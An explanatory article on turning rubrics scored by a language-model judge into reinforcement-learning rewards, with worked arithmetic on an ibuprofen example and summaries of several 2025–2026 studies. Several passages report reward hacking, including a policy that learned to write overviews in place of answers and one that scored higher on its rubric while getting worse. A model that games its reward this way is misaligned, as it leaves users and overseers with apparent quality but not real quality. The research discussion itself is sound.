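# Building a training reward from a rubric scored by a language-model judge

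## How a list of criteria becomes a reward

A rubric-based reward is a way to train language models on tasks that have no answer key. Someone lists what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. A second language model checks each answer against this list and decides which items are true of it. A formula turns those decisions into one number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model being trained so that its later answers score higher. Researchers use the method for medical advice, scientific explanation and other work where two good answers may have no sentences in common.

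The model being trained is the *policy*, and the model that grades its responses is the *judge*, which some papers call a verifier, a grader or an autorater. A *rubric* is a list of *criteria*, and the judge's decision on each criterion is a *verdict*, usually just met or not met. Most rubrics also give each criterion a *weight*, a number for how much it counts, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that criteria should also be explicit, independent of one another, and possible to check in a way that another grader could repeat.

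### Why training needs a number

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions well. In reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy) writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward is the algorithm's only information about how good an answer is, so a quality that doesn't change the reward has no influence on the update.

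For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek had its model write the final answer to each mathematics problem in a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. Programs also tested the model's solutions to competition programming problems on prepared cases, and rewarded answers that kept their reasoning inside the required tags. The first model in that work, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from these program checks alone, and its accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

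Programs of this kind are difficult to fool, but they need a result that a fixed rule can recognise. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* attributes both this reliability and this limitation to the same property. An explanation of a drug interaction, for example, has no correct string to match. A program could search it for the word "bleeding", but it would also find the word in the false claim "ibuprofen carries no risk of bleeding".

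The established tool for such tasks is a learned reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its raw material is the *preference pair*: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to a prompt, and asked for a ranking. Rankings save effort, since a ranking of five answers contains ten pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a number r, and its training lowers the average of

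loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. If the model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, it assigns the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

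A learned reward model and a judge with a rubric are both neural networks that score an answer, but they keep the standard for scoring in different places. The reward model keeps it in its parameters, as whatever regularities best predicted the labelers' choices. Nobody can read it there, and changing it requires collecting new labels. Some of the regularities are also the wrong ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models pick up on length, formatting and the quirks of particular annotators. A rubric is written in text, so a doctor can read it, object to one criterion and have the reward changed the same day. Wolfe gives safety rules as the clearest case, because they change often and each change would make old preference data out of date. The drawback is that a rubric contains only what somebody thought to write down, so it can miss reactions that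 labelers could not have put into words but that their preferences can record.

Scoring answers with a judge also adds computation throughout training. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 64 prompts at every training step. The judge scored all the criteria for an answer in one call, so each step required 2,048 calls before the policy could be updated. Using a separate call for each criterion multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria in the rubric.

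Many training runs combine different sources of reward. For general questions, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs. Another language model produced the preferences by comparing each pair four times, with the answers in random positions. DeepSeek used no learned rewards for mathematics or code. It used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

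Rubrics come from school and university marking, where teachers have long distinguished holistic marking (one grade for the whole essay) from analytic marking (separate grades for, say, ideas, organisation and grammar). They were developed partly because markers often disagreed. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 essays by college freshmen, and traced the systematic differences in their standards to five "schools of thought". An analytic scale for student essays followed in 1966, as Haswell recounts in *Paul B. Diederich?*. From about 2023, language models were good enough to take over the marking. Among the early systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues, MT-Bench has the judge give an overall judgment, while G-Eval scores several dimensions separately. Later work reduced the criteria to yes-or-no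 propositions, as in HealthBench (2025), a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Wolfe finds no single paper that invented the approach, and describes how prompts for judges grew more detailed until they were rubrics, after which researchers began to train on the scores.

### One question and five answers

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood thinner. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, so a good answer should warn them about it. A rubric for this prompt might have five criteria.

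| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| C1: states the bleeding risk | 5 |
| C2: lists warning signs | 3 |
| C3: suggests asking about an alternative | 3 |
| C4: uses plain language | 1 |
| C5: contains a false medical claim | −4 |

C5 describes a fault, so a verdict of "met" counts against the answer. It is also the hardest criterion to judge. A careful reader can judge the other four from the answer alone, but C5 requires medical knowledge that the judge may lack. Bhattarai and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving their judge a source passage to check answers against, which the policy never sees.

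The policy writes five answers. Answer A does everything right. B leaves out the warning signs. C states the risk, lists the warning signs and mentions alternatives, but it uses technical language and adds a false claim, such as that taking the tablet with food removes the danger. D and E use plain language, but D only states the risk, and E only suggests that the user ask about a different painkiller.

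To turn verdicts into a reward, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

The denominator here is 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 16. Answer B earns 5 + 3 + 1 for the criteria it meets and 4 for avoiding the false claim, which makes 13 out of 16.

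| Answer | Criteria met | Points for content | Points for the avoided fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C1, C2, C3, C4 | 12 | 4 | 1.000 |
| B | C1, C3, C4 | 9 | 4 | 0.8125 |
| C | C1, C2, C3, C5 | 11 | 0 | 0.6875 |
| D | C1, C4 | 6 | 4 | 0.625 |
| E | C3, C4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues observe that the program checks used for mathematics and code are a special case, a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. A longer rubric adds partial credit. A single pass-or-fail check can produce only two rewards, while the five verdicts here have 32 possible combinations, which produce 15 different rewards. Partial credit matters most early in training, when few answers are fully right and the algorithm still needs to distinguish bad answers from worse ones.

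The 32 patterns of verdicts share only 15 possible rewards, so some patterns must tie. An answer that lists warning signs and suggests an alternative but doesn't state the risk earns 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 points and a reward of 0.625, the same as D. A pharmacist might see a large difference between those two answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, cite such ties as one reason to replace the sum with a statistical model that treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about quality. The formula also oddly gives 4/16, or 0.25, to an answer that meets none of the five criteria, because the answer says nothing false.

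*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents a different formula as standard. It subtracts the weight of each fault committed, divides by the positive weights alone and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The five answers then earn 1.000, 0.750, 0.583, 0.500 and 0.333, in the same order as before. The two formulas differ in how they treat the lowest-scoring answers. An answer that uses plain language but contains a falsehood, and meets no other criterion, would get −0.25, which is raised to 0. An answer that meets no positive criterion but commits no fault also gets 0. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives these answers 0.0625 and 0.25 respectively. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewording the fault as a virtue ("avoids misinformation"), which is arithmetically equivalent to the main formula.

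C beats D on either formula. C earns 6 points that D misses, for warning signs and the alternative, and loses 1 for jargon and 4 for the false claim, so it finishes one point ahead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the general weakness: in a weighted sum, an answer can fail on something critical and recover the loss on easier items. The weights in the example are not unusual, either. Gunjal and colleagues set a pitfall at 0.9 of the weight of an essential criterion, and here the ratio is 0.8.

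*Eat Your Precision* (2026) offers a reason why such results should be common. A rubric can list the required content of an answer in many items, but nobody can list all the ways an answer might go wrong, so faults get only a few. Each extra sentence therefore has more chances to earn points than to lose them. The paper proposes deducting at least as many points for a fault as the answer could gain from the content items that the fault guards. In the example, a fault weight above 5 would put C below D, and one above 7 would put C last.

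### From rewards to a training step

The rewards still have to change the policy. Most of the work on rubrics uses *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result of that comparison is the *advantage*:

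advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes less computation. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and Yazdani and colleagues used 8.

The rewards for the five answers have a mean of 3.625 / 5 = 0.725. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.1453, so the population standard deviation is √(0.1453 / 5) = 0.170.

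| Answer | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.275 | 1.61 |
| B | 0.8125 | 0.0875 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.6875 | −0.0375 | −0.22 |
| D | 0.625 | −0.100 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.5 | −0.225 | −1.32 |

(Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, 0.191 here, which shrinks every advantage by about a tenth and changes nothing else.)

The algorithm now raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Two mechanisms keep the update small. The first removes the incentive to move a probability further in the favoured direction once its ratio to its old value passes a set limit. The second penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Rescaling all the rewards or shifting them by a constant leaves the advantages unchanged, because they depend only on the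 rewards' relative positions. The formula from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore gives the same five advantages, as long as its cut-off does not apply.

This step pushes down the probability of both C and D, but it pushes D down more than twice as hard, so the update favours the answer with the falsehood over the short, true one. The update also doesn't single out the faulty part of C, because every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The tokens in the false sentence about food and those in the correct warning about bleeding all get −0.22.

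The problem is worse if the policy is not yet good enough to write A or B. In a group of only C, D and E, the mean falls to 0.604 and the advantages become 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Training now reinforces C most, although its verdicts and reward have not changed. If every reward in a group is equal, subtracting the mean leaves zeros. Bhattarai and colleagues set the advantages to zero in this case, so the judge's verdicts contribute nothing to the update. Partial credit helps by making such groups rarer.

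### Checking the reward against people

The policy learns to raise a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the quality people want. Checking how well the number tracks that quality requires *ground truth*, a standard from outside the rubric, usually human preferences or expert labels.

Suppose that people who know the subject rank the five answers A, B, D, E, C. Their top two match the reward's. They put C last because a user who believes its false claim might be harmed, whereas E, though thin, tells the user to ask someone. A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings match, on a scale from −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. Two versions are in common use.

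Spearman's rho compares the positions. For n items without ties, with d as the difference between an item's two ranks,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

A and B have the same rank in both orders. C ranks third by reward and fifth by human judgment, so its d² is 4. D and E each differ by one rank, so each has a d² of 1. The d² values sum to 6, so rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead:

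tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Five answers make ten pairs. The rewards and the readers' rankings give the same order for eight pairs and opposite orders for C against D and C against E, so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Each pair is also a preference pair, so the result can be reported as an accuracy of 80%, the share of pairs in which the answer readers preferred has the higher reward. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one.

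Neither figure measures how serious the mistakes are. Another reward might rank the answers B, D, A, E, C. It puts the best answer third, behind two that are sound but less complete, and leaves the falsehood at the bottom. Its rho is 0.7 and its tau is 0.6, the same as for the reward that promotes a dangerous claim to third place. Anyone choosing between the two would have to look at which pairs each one puts in the wrong order.

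All this treats the human ranking as fixed, but people do not agree that well. In the 1961 study of essay marking, 94% of the essays received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between two readers was 0.31. Agreement is higher when people judge the outputs of language models, but it is still far from complete. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that even the researchers who designed the task chose the same best answer out of four only about 60% of the time.

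Disagreement among labelers limits how accurately any reward can predict their choices. Suppose each labeler sides with the majority with probability p, independently of the others. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 72.6% implies a p of about 0.84. Even a reward that matched the majority on every pair would contradict about 16% of the individual labels. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, which is a much better result against a limit of 84% than against 100%.

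So "ground truth" is shorthand for a decision about whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Taking a majority or an average works well against carelessness and personal taste, to which Diederich and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation in their grades. It helps much less with the five schools of thought they describe, because readers who share a standard do not cancel one another out, and the average depends on how many readers from each school took part. In the worked example, suppose another reader ranks C above E because E never mentions bleeding. Measured against that reader's order (A, B, D, C, E), the same reward has a rho of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8, even though neither the rubric nor the judge has improved.

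Agreement with labelers also doesn't show that the labelers were right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns against testing a model on the same group of people whose labels trained it, since success shows only that the model fits those labels, and training encourages the model to exploit their quirks. Mahmoud and colleagues check their training judge against a panel of three stronger language models. They explicitly call the panel a reference rather than ground truth, even though its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

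Researchers disagree about how to bring the proxy closer to what people want. Some, including Bhattarai and colleagues, favour scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores with a fixed formula, because anyone can then trace the reward to its parts and the judge's independent errors partly cancel. Others have the judge read the whole answer, with or without the rubric, and give a single score, because they think a good reader can judge how much a false statement matters in context better than a fixed sum can. A third group prefers to learn from preferences, fitting the weights or even the criteria to pairs of answers that people have ranked. A fourth group distrusts any judge as a training target. It can cite Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a policy with a strong judge and found that it did better on the rubric, but that judges without the rubric preferred the model from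 before training.

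## The case for scoring each criterion separately

A judge that gives a whole answer one grade has to notice everything that matters and decide how much each thing should count. Supporters of separate scoring think that language models do this unreliably and do much better with narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions bleeding. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model use a scale from 0 to 100 to rate attempts to translate a short greeting into Spanish. With only a general instruction to grade quality, the model gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a checklist covering whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. They picked the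 example to make the point, but they also tested the idea in training, and those results are at the end of this section.

Separate verdicts also let people trace a reward to its parts and, over thousands of answers, find weaknesses that a single grade per answer can hide. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case, 11 language models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, on matters such as disclaimers and communication, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the case.

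Scoring each criterion separately can also save money. It takes expertise to know what a good answer contains, but often not to check whether a particular answer contains it, so an expert can write the rubric once and a cheap model can apply it many times. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) divided the work this way in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Their coders had no clinical expertise. The researchers took criteria that physicians had already written for another purpose and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, apply 41,180 of them to 3,474 Overviews. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and only 21.6% of those for completeness.

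### Writing a criterion

Scoring each criterion separately works only if the criteria are well worded. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write their rubrics and give it a page of rules, with good and bad examples. Under these rules, each criterion should cover one thing, so a criterion that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first American president and to say that he had two terms should be split in two. It should contain everything the judge needs, so it should say "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "Mentions the capital city of Canada", which requires the judge to know the capital. It should be specific enough to be true or false, which rules out "the response must be accurate". Two criteria should not punish the same mistake. As a rule of thumb, a model should fail about half the criteria. This last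 rule makes sense under GRPO, where a criterion that every answer in a group meets has no effect on the advantages.

Suppose someone had written this criterion for the ibuprofen question, with a weight of 11, in place of C1, C2 and C3:

> Explains the dangers of the combination, tells the user what to watch for and offers a safer option.

It sounds sensible, but answer B does two of the three things. A strict judge would say "not met", and B's reward would fall from 0.8125 to 0.3125, level with D and E. Answer C, which contains the false claim, would move up to second place. A lenient judge would say "met" and B would tie with A. The reward would then depend on how the judge happens to read the word "and". A better version is:

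- States that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding. (5)
- Names at least two warning signs of bleeding, such as black stools or unusual bruising. (3)
- Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about a different painkiller, such as paracetamol. (3)

The new version also supplies medical content, so a judge can score the second criterion correctly even if it hasn't learned that black stools can be a sign of bleeding.

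Criteria that describe faults are harder to write. C5, "contains a false medical claim", breaks the rule about including what the judge needs, because it doesn't say which claims are false. "Says that taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk" follows the rule but catches only that one false claim. The physicians whose criteria Agnoli and colleagues borrowed wrote both general and specific faults. One specific example, worth −8 points, is "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" (warfarin is a blood thinner). Where the rubric listed a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews contained one, so listing predictable errors is worth the effort. A general criterion is still needed for errors that nobody predicted, but the judge can catch only those it knows enough to recognize.

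### Criteria from experts

Those borrowed criteria come from HealthBench, the best-known rubric set written by experts, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For instance, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned.

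OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and checked it against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data for this check as 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. OpenAI measured agreement with *macro F1*, which is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The F1 for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the proportion of cases deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro F1 penalizes a judge that always gives the more common verdict. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them on 77% of verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

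GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases, the model scored 0.707 and physicians measured against one another scored 0.681. By this standard, the judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but the standard is modest because physicians split on 22.5% of the cases.

Another gap in the check is that it covers only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In the study of AI Overviews, physicians had written 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria, or 85%, each for one particular conversation. *ClinConsensus* offers some evidence on criteria of that kind. Two separate groups of physicians each gave 82,500 verdicts on the same answers, and their macro F1 against each other averaged 0.772 across the models they graded. That is higher than the figure for HealthBench's physicians, which is consistent with narrow questions being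 easier, although the two projects differ in language, cases and graders. The same data supports the economic argument. A judge with only 8 billion parameters averaged 0.826 against the two groups after training on physicians' verdicts about other models' answers. GPT-5.1, a much larger model instructed to grade strictly, reached 0.759.

Better wording has a limited effect, however. Borgohain and Mariathas studied why HealthBench's physicians disagreed and found that the criterion being judged explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation. Most of the variation came from the particular case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the user's question left out context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Repairing the question may therefore help more than rewording the criterion. But all 34 criteria were general by design, so the analysis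 can't show how well physicians would agree on one as narrow as C1.

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present another expert-written set, for grading the long reports that AI research agents produce. One expert drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third made a final check. The experts had strong technical backgrounds but weren't specialists in every topic. The set has 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, with weights from −5 to 5. Adding short examples in brackets to the criteria raised a judge's macro F1 against human graders by 0.01 to 0.03, while having a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifications and examples lowered it by about 0.2. Some of that drop may have occurred because a rewritten criterion can differ in meaning from the one the human graders used, but the extra length did not make the criteria clearer.

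Experts need many hours to write rubrics. ResearchRubrics took over 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt. ClinConsensus needed 8 to 16 hours of a physician's time to write each case with its rubric, and a few more to review it. A training run may use thousands of prompts, and at ResearchRubrics' rate, the 5,000 in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments would need about 140,000 hours. Most rubrics for training therefore come from a language model.

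### Criteria from contrasting strong answers

The simplest way to get a rubric from a model is to show it the prompt and ask for criteria. Zhang and colleagues start with this method, then fix what they see as its main weakness, which is that the criteria tend to cover the basics, so good answers all pass and the rubric doesn't distinguish between them.

They argue that this is the worst place for a reward to be blind. Under the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, the best policy has a known form:

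new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential concentrates the policy on whatever the reward ranks highest. If the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, answers from the top tenth end up with 63% of the probability, and the entire bottom half with less than 1%. Mistakes in ordering bad answers therefore cost almost nothing, while mistakes among the best answers decide what the policy learns. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly already comes close to the ideal result, provided that the policy can move a moderate distance from the original model.

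One method starts with a pool of answers from strong models, which are scored with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two answers and revises the rubric to reflect how they differ, and the cycle repeats. In one case, a girl had pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. The top two answers both correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 identified that only one of them recommended an urgent scan. It added a criterion for the scan and made some smaller changes, after which the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27. A doctor would probably approve of that criterion. But the procedure only guarantees that a new criterion separates the two answers, and it relies on GPT-4.1's medical judgment to decide whether the difference makes one answer better.

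To test the rubrics, researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and had GPT-4.1 choose between its answers and those of a finished model of the same size. On health questions, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons when the rubrics were written from the prompt alone. It won 26.5% when GPT-4.1 had revised each rubric using one pair of strong answers, and 34.4% after four rounds of revision using answers from 16 models. The rubrics were meant to replace a learned reward model, which was trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between Qwen's own answers. Training with that reward model gave a win rate of 26.8%, higher than with the prompt-only rubrics.

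GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which could favour rubrics that reflect its own biases. HealthBench is a useful second check because its criteria come from physicians. The policies' scores there also rose, from 0.300 with the prompt-only rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

The revised rubrics still often fail to match GPT-4.1's preference between two answers. On pairs from the stronger Qwen model, the prompt-only rubrics matched it 40.3% of the time and the best-trained policy's rubrics 47.9%, counting ties as errors. On pairs from the weaker base model, the figures were 66.2% and 69.8%.

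### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

A method from Meta goes further and tries to remove bad criteria as well as add good ones. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, call it Recursive Rubric Decomposition. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes a first set of criteria. In the main experiments, four answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
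2. A judge checks every criterion against all eight answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, it is too coarse, and the model proposes finer criteria on the same subject.
3. Two filters remove bad proposals. One drops any criterion that favours an answer from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over one from a strong model (GPT-4o), on the theory that such a criterion probably points the wrong way. The other drops criteria that overlap with ones already on the list.
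4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, a sign that the model is running out of useful ideas.
5. A formula sets the weights so that criteria which tend to agree don't count several times over.

If six of eight answers about ibuprofen listed some warning signs, C2 would do little to separate them. The model might then propose the criteria "names black stools as a sign of internal bleeding" and "says which signs need emergency care". The lists grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

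Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two benchmarks by having GPT-4o choose the better of two answers. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which contains hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o had written both answers in each of these pairs. The other benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has about 10,000 pairs with preferences from users of a public chatbot site.

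| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench (%) | Users' preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, full method | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The full method is clearly the best, but the table gives weaker support for separate scoring in general. On users' preferences, every simpler rubric did worse than no rubric. When Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-4o, the same was true on both tests.

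The sample answers seem to matter as much as the procedure. With eight answers from GPT-4o alone, the full method's accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3%, which eliminated more than half of the gain over using no rubric. With answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it was 72.4%. Shen and colleagues credit exposure to different styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini is the stronger model and its answers contained solutions that GPT-4o couldn't find, which then reached the judge through the rubric. That would still be useful, and it fits the idea of a strong model writing a rubric for a weaker one to apply. But part of the 17.7-point gain would then come from knowledge rather than from splitting the question into pieces.

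### How a rubric can make a judge worse

The 42.9% for rubrics written from the prompt alone is below chance. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria, which add noise or distract the judge. Suppose one of two solutions to a mathematics problem contains a subtle error. A judge without a rubric can compare them directly and may spot the error. A judge given criteria such as "explains each step" and "is clearly organised" will often pass both solutions, or prefer the more polished one even if it is wrong. Ties may account for part of the low figure, since two responses can pass the same number of criteria, leaving no winner.

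Their theory shows more exactly what a rubric needs. Treat each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. Let μ be how far an average vote leans towards the truly better answer, σ² the noise in each vote, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two votes. With m equally good criteria and equal weights, the chance that the total picks the wrong answer is at most

exp(−m μ² / (2σ² (1 + (m − 1)ρ))).

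If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and every new criterion lowers the limit. This is the main mathematical argument for separate scoring, because combining many weak votes produces a more reliable result. For example, if 21 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 83% of the time.

Correlation between criteria quickly reduces this benefit. In the formula, m criteria with correlation ρ are equivalent to only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 20 criteria are equivalent to about 4, and no number of criteria is equivalent to more than 5. A rubric with separate criteria for "thorough", "detailed" and "comprehensive" mostly measures length three times. The formula also assumes that every criterion tends to favour the better answer. One that tends to favour the worse answer makes the total less accurate, and a model that has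 seen only the prompt cannot detect this.

The filter for misaligned criteria addresses this last problem with a rough guess that the stronger model's answer is better, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. People sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, for instance because it is shorter, more cautious or more open about uncertainty. If the weaker model habitually told users to ask a pharmacist and the stronger one didn't, the filter would throw out C3. Shen and colleagues recommend switching the filter off in such areas, or comparing several strong models instead of relying on one. Splitting criteria too finely can also leave them describing quirks of the eight sample answers.

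The better rubrics also led to better training results. With 4,000 everyday prompts and an open model from OpenAI as the judge, the full method raised the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B from 77.9% to 82.8% on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks. Rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* raised it to 78.6%, and a judge with no rubric raised it to 78.5%.

### Verdicts and calls to the judge

Verdicts so far have been either "met" or "not met". An answer that lists one warning sign when C2 requires two gets no points for that criterion, which seems harsh. Sharma and colleagues tried a middle level, "partially satisfied", worth half the points. The judges agreed poorly with human graders, with a macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.57. Counting every "partially satisfied" verdict as "not met" raised the macro F1 to between 0.72 and 0.76. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without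 making the scores more informative.

The gap of about 20 points overstates the advantage of grading with two levels instead of three. The two-level verdicts came from merging two of the three levels, not from grading the reports again. Merging erases every disagreement between those two levels, and it also raises the score expected by chance. Random guessing among three equally common verdicts gives a macro F1 of 0.33, and merging two of them raises it to 0.50, a gain of 17 points without any improvement in the guesses. Using two levels didn't change the ranking of the three research agents, though each scored 6 to 8 points lower without partial credit.

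Two levels are still a reasonable default, because splitting a criterion also allows partial credit. "Names one warning sign" and "names a second warning sign" would give the incomplete answer half the points, and the judge would never have to decide what "partially" means. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had their judge score each item from 0 to 100. They averaged 25 sampled scores per item to reduce noise, which takes a lot of compute.

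The number of requests required also affects how many criteria the judge is given at once. HealthBench's procedure makes a separate request for each criterion, so Agnoli and colleagues needed 41,180 requests. Zhang and colleagues send the whole rubric in one request and get back a list of yes-or-no verdicts. Their health experiment went through 5,000 prompts twice, with 16 answers per prompt each time, for a total of 160,000 requests. A separate request for each of 12 criteria would have raised the total to 1.9 million.

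Scoring each criterion separately costs more, but it may make the judge's errors more independent. A judge that has just answered "yes" to four criteria may be more likely to answer "yes" to a fifth, and correlated errors give a worse result in the formula above. On the other hand, a judge that sees the full list can avoid counting one sentence of the answer towards two criteria. Neither Agnoli and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured the difference, so for now the choice depends on budget and plausible reasoning.

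### Training on checklists

The experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues is the closest to a direct comparison of separate scoring with the alternatives. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and made a checklist for each. Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. If a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, the model wrote that program, and the researchers averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

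In early runs, some policies learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a maximum-weight item to every checklist that required a direct, on-topic reply in a suitable tone.

The researchers used the checklist scores to compare answers, not as rewards in the way GRPO does. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt, the scores determined which was better, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. They then trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other and needs no reward during training. For comparison, they also chose the better answers with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge, using nearly the same instructions and 25 samples but no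 checklist.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

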